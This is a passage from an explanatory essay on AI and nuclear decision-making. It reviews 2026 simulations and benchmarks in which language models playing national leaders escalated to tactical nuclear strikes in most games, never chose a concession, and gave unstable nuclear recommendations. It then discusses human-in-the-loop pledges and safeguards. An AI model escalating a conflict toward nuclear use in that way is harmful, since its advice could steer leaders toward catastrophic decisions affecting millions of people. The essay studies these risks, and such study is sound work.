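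The researchers then showed people both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent, because the less deadly strike now looked moderate. The experiment did not involve AI, and it surveyed members of the public rather than presidents. But it is directly relevant to software that drafts or ranks a leader's options, which could get every casualty estimate right and still make a nuclear strike more attractive by listing a worse one next to it.

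### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Two experiments from 2026 tested what today's chatbots might contribute to such a menu. In the first, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

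Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story.

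All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more violent one. In *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that these accidents could only escalate a crisis, and happened only after it had reached the nuclear level. The objection is fair for the all-out wars, but it doesn't explain why the models so often chose tactical strikes. A better reason for caution about the results is that the models were playing national leaders trying to win, and were not asked for advice.

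Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to asking models for advice. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and asked each to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. They asked every version of each question five times, with the options in random order. The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

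The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they count different things. Payne counted whole games, which had many turns to cross the line and an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers.

The answers were also unstable, which is more worrying for a leader. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked once would get a fluent, confident recommendation and no hint that asking again might produce a different one. Consistency is little comfort, because Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

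Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human answers for comparison and that the format did not let a model ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time.

Some researchers think the alarm about escalation is overdone. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of an earlier war game with a small model that had little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to first think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

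Their evidence comes from one model, and they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other goals. The result is also worrying, because if an instruction of fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's aggression, whoever writes the instructions has a large influence on the advice, and the leader who reads that advice may never see the instructions.

### Would a leader listen?

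One objection is that no leader would let a machine decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* confidently predicts that AI will not start one anytime soon, and attributes the danger to people. At the Federation of American Scientists workshop, participants with government experience gave reasons to think leaders would hold back. They said that people in nuclear command avoid risks, and that national leaders tend to be older and may trust AI less. Others at the workshop disagreed, and said that leaders are often more willing to accept AI than the people who work under them.

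In Slovic and Lin's account, AI can influence a leader's decision without recommending anything, because it can shape what the leader believes is happening. Their concern therefore applies even if a president is unlikely to order a strike just because a computer recommended it. A leader might also have a reason to give up some control deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to Payne's summary of their earlier experiments, automated threats may be more credible because they leave people less control.

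AI advice could help leaders see where a crisis is heading. Elbaum and Panter suggest that language models could predict an adversary's moves and run far more war games than people have time for. Some of the workshop's participants thought AI might correct for human biases. Despite his results, Payne considers simulation a powerful tool for strategists if they calibrate it against how people reason.

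His own games give mixed support. The models usually forecast their opponents well but failed badly in some of the games with deadlines. In one final turn, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. A model that has learned from an opponent's ordinary behaviour may be least reliable when that behaviour changes. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

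This suggests using such forecasts well before a crisis, when planners have weeks to question them. The workshop's presenters likewise worried more about AI outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs people have time to check. A simulation that showed officials in advance how a limited strike might escalate could improve the options in the president's briefcase without anyone having to trust it during the eleven minutes.

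## Whether keeping a human in the launch decision is enough

Governments have mostly answered worries about AI in nuclear command by promising that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), have all made some version of this promise, and so have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists nothing comparable from Israel or North Korea.

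### What governments have promised

The main statements differ in what they cover and in how firmly they bind anyone.

| Statement | Key wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, Britain and the United States, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Policy statement submitted to an NPT conference |
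| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement, not binding |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the need for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decision | Law, but in the form of a statement of policy |
| Nobel laureates' declaration, July 2025 | Asks for meaningful human control and oversight of nuclear command | Advice from private citizens |
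| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" | The US Treasury Secretary's spoken account |

The 2022 working paper has the broadest wording of the government texts on nuclear weapons, because "informing" covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader before any order. But the three governments did not mention AI in it, as the retired air force general Jack Shanahan points out in an article for the Arms Control Association. He adds that American officials put almost the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The administration may have dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" only to shorten the sentence,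 but it could satisfy the new wording with fewer people doing less.

Biden and Xi's statement covers only the launch decision. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House's sentence on this, which does not mention AI, although the Chinese version did. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, said that neither government had been about to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons. He called human control "a good place to start", according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

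Section 1638 is the only American statute on the Arms Control Association's list. In it, Congress wrote "should not" rather than the "shall not" of a prohibition. Congress also called for human action in carrying out the president's decision, a step that comes after the president has heard the warning and the advice.

The newest promise is the hardest to assess. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to "major military actions", without mentioning nuclear weapons either time. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so for now there is no agreed text to hold either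 government to. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports China's own account, which was that AI should stay "always under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It could turn out to be broader than the 2024 statement, since it seems to cover conventional war as well.

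China and the US took a more practical step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Russia accepts human control as a limit on military AI but opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. Russia is right about the definitions, though the objection also suits a government that dislikes outside rules. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states still have no shared understanding of "human control" or "human in the loop".

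### What the promises leave out

Sagan has not published an assessment of these pledges, so the following is an inference from his work on accidents.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began with test data and a failing chip, long before anyone would have asked the president for a decision. If Brzezinski had woken Carter in June 1980, and Carter had believed the warning and ordered a launch, humans would have made the decision and carried it out. The launch would have been based on a false warning, yet consistent with every promise the United States has since made about the launch order.

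AI could make that kind of compliance even less meaningful. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. This technically keeps a human in the loop, but all of the leader's information comes from the machine. The broader wording of the 2022 paper would help only if governments settled how much a person has to do, because an officer who glances at a model's assessment and forwards it is in some sense involved in informing the president.

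It is also hard for governments to judge whether their own forces are complying with the pledges. Sagan found that nuclear forces left near misses out of their official reports, and the pledges do little to change that. Kimball observes that the pledges lack agreed definitions and any means of holding governments to account. A president could sincerely believe that officers were checking a model's output when they had stopped months earlier and nobody had told headquarters. A command that must be able to retaliate within minutes also has a reason to choose the quickest form of human approval, which might be one person pressing a key to confirm.

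The pledges still have some value because they rule out a launch that no person has approved, and officers and legislators can cite them against a proposal to remove people from the launch decision. Few governments now want a system that could launch without human approval, so the pledges have required little of them, but the pledges may matter more if the technology becomes tempting.

Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on military AI, reaches a similar conclusion from that experience. He thinks the consensus about launch orders has overshadowed the less understood risk that AI elsewhere in the military may give leaders false confidence in what they are told. The air force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many others feed information into them. An intelligence tool unrelated to nuclear weapons could therefore influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing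 that AI was involved. Shanahan wants commanders to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants exercises that trace how errors spread between systems.

Disclosure of AI use is a modest and sensible demand. In the case of the Chinese ship in 2026, readers mistook a chatbot's guess for an analyst's finding because nothing in the report indicated that it came from a chatbot. Disclosure would be less useful once AI had contributed to nearly every assessment, because readers could no longer use the label to tell which ones needed extra caution.

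In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Six months later, the head of US Strategic Command testified that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). That mission is wider than nuclear command, and the commander was talking about interpreting large amounts of data, but Shanahan was worried about this sort of indirect influence.

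### When the human is the danger

The best argument for human control is that officers caught the false alarms. But Sagan has also studied what people do with nuclear weapons when there is no false alarm, and those results are less reassuring.

In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world. Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode in a 2003 article, "The Madman Nuclear Alert". Nixon wanted Soviet leaders to think he might do something reckless over Vietnam, so that they would press North Vietnam to make concessions. For more than two weeks, American forces took steps that Soviet intelligence, but not the public, was meant to notice. Near the end, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. The air force had stopped such flights the year before, after a B-52 crashed in Greenland with four hydrogen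 bombs on board.

The commanders who carried out these orders did not know what the alert was for. Sagan and Suri concluded that the operations were more dangerous than the White House understood. The Soviet Union was in a border conflict with China, so its leaders could easily have linked the American moves to it. No concession on Vietnam followed.

Humans were in full control throughout. Nixon chose to run the risk, and the military obeyed without knowing enough to warn him. The episode is some evidence that a leader may use nuclear forces to send a message that the other side misreads, which none of the pledges in the table would have prevented. It is poor evidence that a president would launch without cause, because Nixon was not trying to start a war.

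The public might not restrain such a leader either. In a 2017 article, "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran", Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a survey experiment in which Americans read about an imaginary war. Iran had attacked a US aircraft carrier, the United States had invaded, and the invasion had stalled. The president could fight on to Tehran and expect to lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read 2 million.

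In the first group, 55.6 per cent preferred the bomb, compared with 47.7 per cent in the second. Close to 60 per cent in each group said they would approve if the president had already ordered the strike. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was unlikely to hold back a president who was seriously considering nuclear use.

People answering a questionnaire don't have to live with the result, and a real president would hear about fallout, allies and retaliation. A survey Slovic and Lin reported this year used a similar story and found support of around 30 per cent, so the level evidently varies a good deal with the date or the exact question. Neither figure is evidence that horror at nuclear weapons is a reliable safeguard, or that a machine would be more restrained, and the chatbots in Payne's games were not more restrained.

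### Limits on what a president may order

Sagan has argued for limits on nuclear use for reasons unrelated to AI. In a 2009 article, "The Case for No First Use", he urged the United States to declare that it would not use nuclear weapons first. He thought that threatening a nuclear response to chemical or biological attacks did little to deter them and encouraged other countries to value nuclear weapons. He had warned earlier that a president who made such a threat might feel obliged to carry it out to protect the country's reputation. Opponents reply that a no-first-use pledge would frighten allies who rely on American protection, and that adversaries would not believe it.

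Sagan and the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis proposed in 2016 that the United States should not use a nuclear weapon against any target that conventional weapons could reliably destroy. In 2021 Sagan and Allen Weiner argued that the laws of war forbid deliberate nuclear attacks on civilians, even in reprisal for an attack on a country's own civilians.

None of these proposals was about AI, and they would help with only some of its dangers. A no-first-use policy would rule out the strike on Mashhad. It would do much less to prevent a launch on a false warning, because the president would believe that the enemy had already struck first. Legal limits could narrow the options that software or staff present to a president and would give officers a reason to refuse an unlawful order, but they would not help an officer judge whether the radar was right.

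Kimball combines similar ideas with an argument about AI. He wants the nuclear powers to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Moving away from prompt retaliation would help most with false alarms. Firebreaks are harder to judge because Kimball says more about their purpose than their design, and as another automatic safeguard, they could fail in unexpected ways.

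### Checking the whole system

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic inspection of a country's nuclear forces and related systems, intended to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed country now needs a review that takes account of AI. She doubts that reviewers can still assume, as earlier ones could, that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement is central.

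Outside review fits Sagan's account of organisations better than the other proposals do, though the connection is an inference. Outside reviewers could look for near misses that a command had explained away or never recorded, as Hart and Goldwater did in 1980. They would need access to log books and junior officers as well as official reports. But reviews can become a ritual in which each inspection certifies that the last failure has been fixed, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to know whether that is true.

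Lin's five principles are meant for officials deciding whether to install a particular AI tool.

1. People remain the most important part of nuclear command, and "meaningful human control" describes their role better than "in the loop".
2. Officials should judge AI together with the country's forces and plans. A country without vulnerable silo missiles, for example, has less to fear from a false warning.
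3. International limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because nobody could verify them.
4. Countries can still reduce the risks from their own use of AI through self-restraint.
5. In the right place, AI can strengthen human control, for instance by helping to screen the people who handle nuclear weapons.

The fourth principle has the most practical detail. Lin considers a use less risky if mistakes would do little harm, if businesses are developing something similar, and if people have time to review the output. It also helps if someone can check the output against known facts, if the system can run without the AI, and if the damage from a failure can be limited. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on most of these tests. A model that decides whether a missile attack is under way does badly on potential harm, time for review and facts to check the output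 against. Lin gives no formula for weighing the tests, so an official who wants to use AI could probably justify many uses.

Lin also writes that an AI combining all the early warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because realistic exercise data looks like what the sensors would show in a real attack. That depends on where the AI got its data. A model connected directly to the satellites and radars could have exposed the mistake, but one that read the same processed feed as the officers' screens would have made the same error.

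Lin is pessimistic about treaties because satellites can count silos but cannot see software, and inspectors could not easily tell what a computer was for. Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania research centre, is more hopeful, arguing that militaries absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years, and that some standards for testing AI are already public because the technology is commercial. This makes an agreement easier to write, but does not help much with catching a government that breaks it.

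The officials who apply Lin's tests will often belong to the organisation that wants the tool, and Sagan's research gives reason to doubt that they will be strict. The tests would work better if an independent fail-safe review later checked how officials had used them.

### Could automated threats keep the peace?

Everything above assumes that more human control is safer. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have examined why a government might want less of it.

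A nuclear threat against a country that can strike back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide and the leader can always back down. If a machine will launch automatically when the other side crosses a line, the leader can't back down. Nixon tried to make his threats believable in 1969 by seeming reckless.

In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz describe testing this on 800 British adults in September 2023. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, that come to Estonia's aid. About 400 respondents read that Russia had automated the threat, and the others read a version without automation. Britain was a hard test because it has its own nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed members of the British parliament. They report that automation made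 the threat more credible and respondents more willing to give way.

They regard this as a warning and call such systems incredibly dangerous. In their scenario, automation helps an aggressor keep what it has seized. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, however, favour an automated system for defence and have argued that the United States needs its own version of Dead Hand. This Soviet system monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. The best argument for such a system is that leaders who know retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Dead Hand left the last step to a person, so it would have met a simple "human in the loop" rule, although that officer might have known only what the system reported.

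The experiment measured whether people believed the threat, and its subjects did not have to consider what happens when the machine is wrong. A real government would also have to convince its enemy that it had kept no secret way to call off the launch. If it really had kept none, officers like those who checked the sensors during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could not stop a launch even after finding that the alarm was false.
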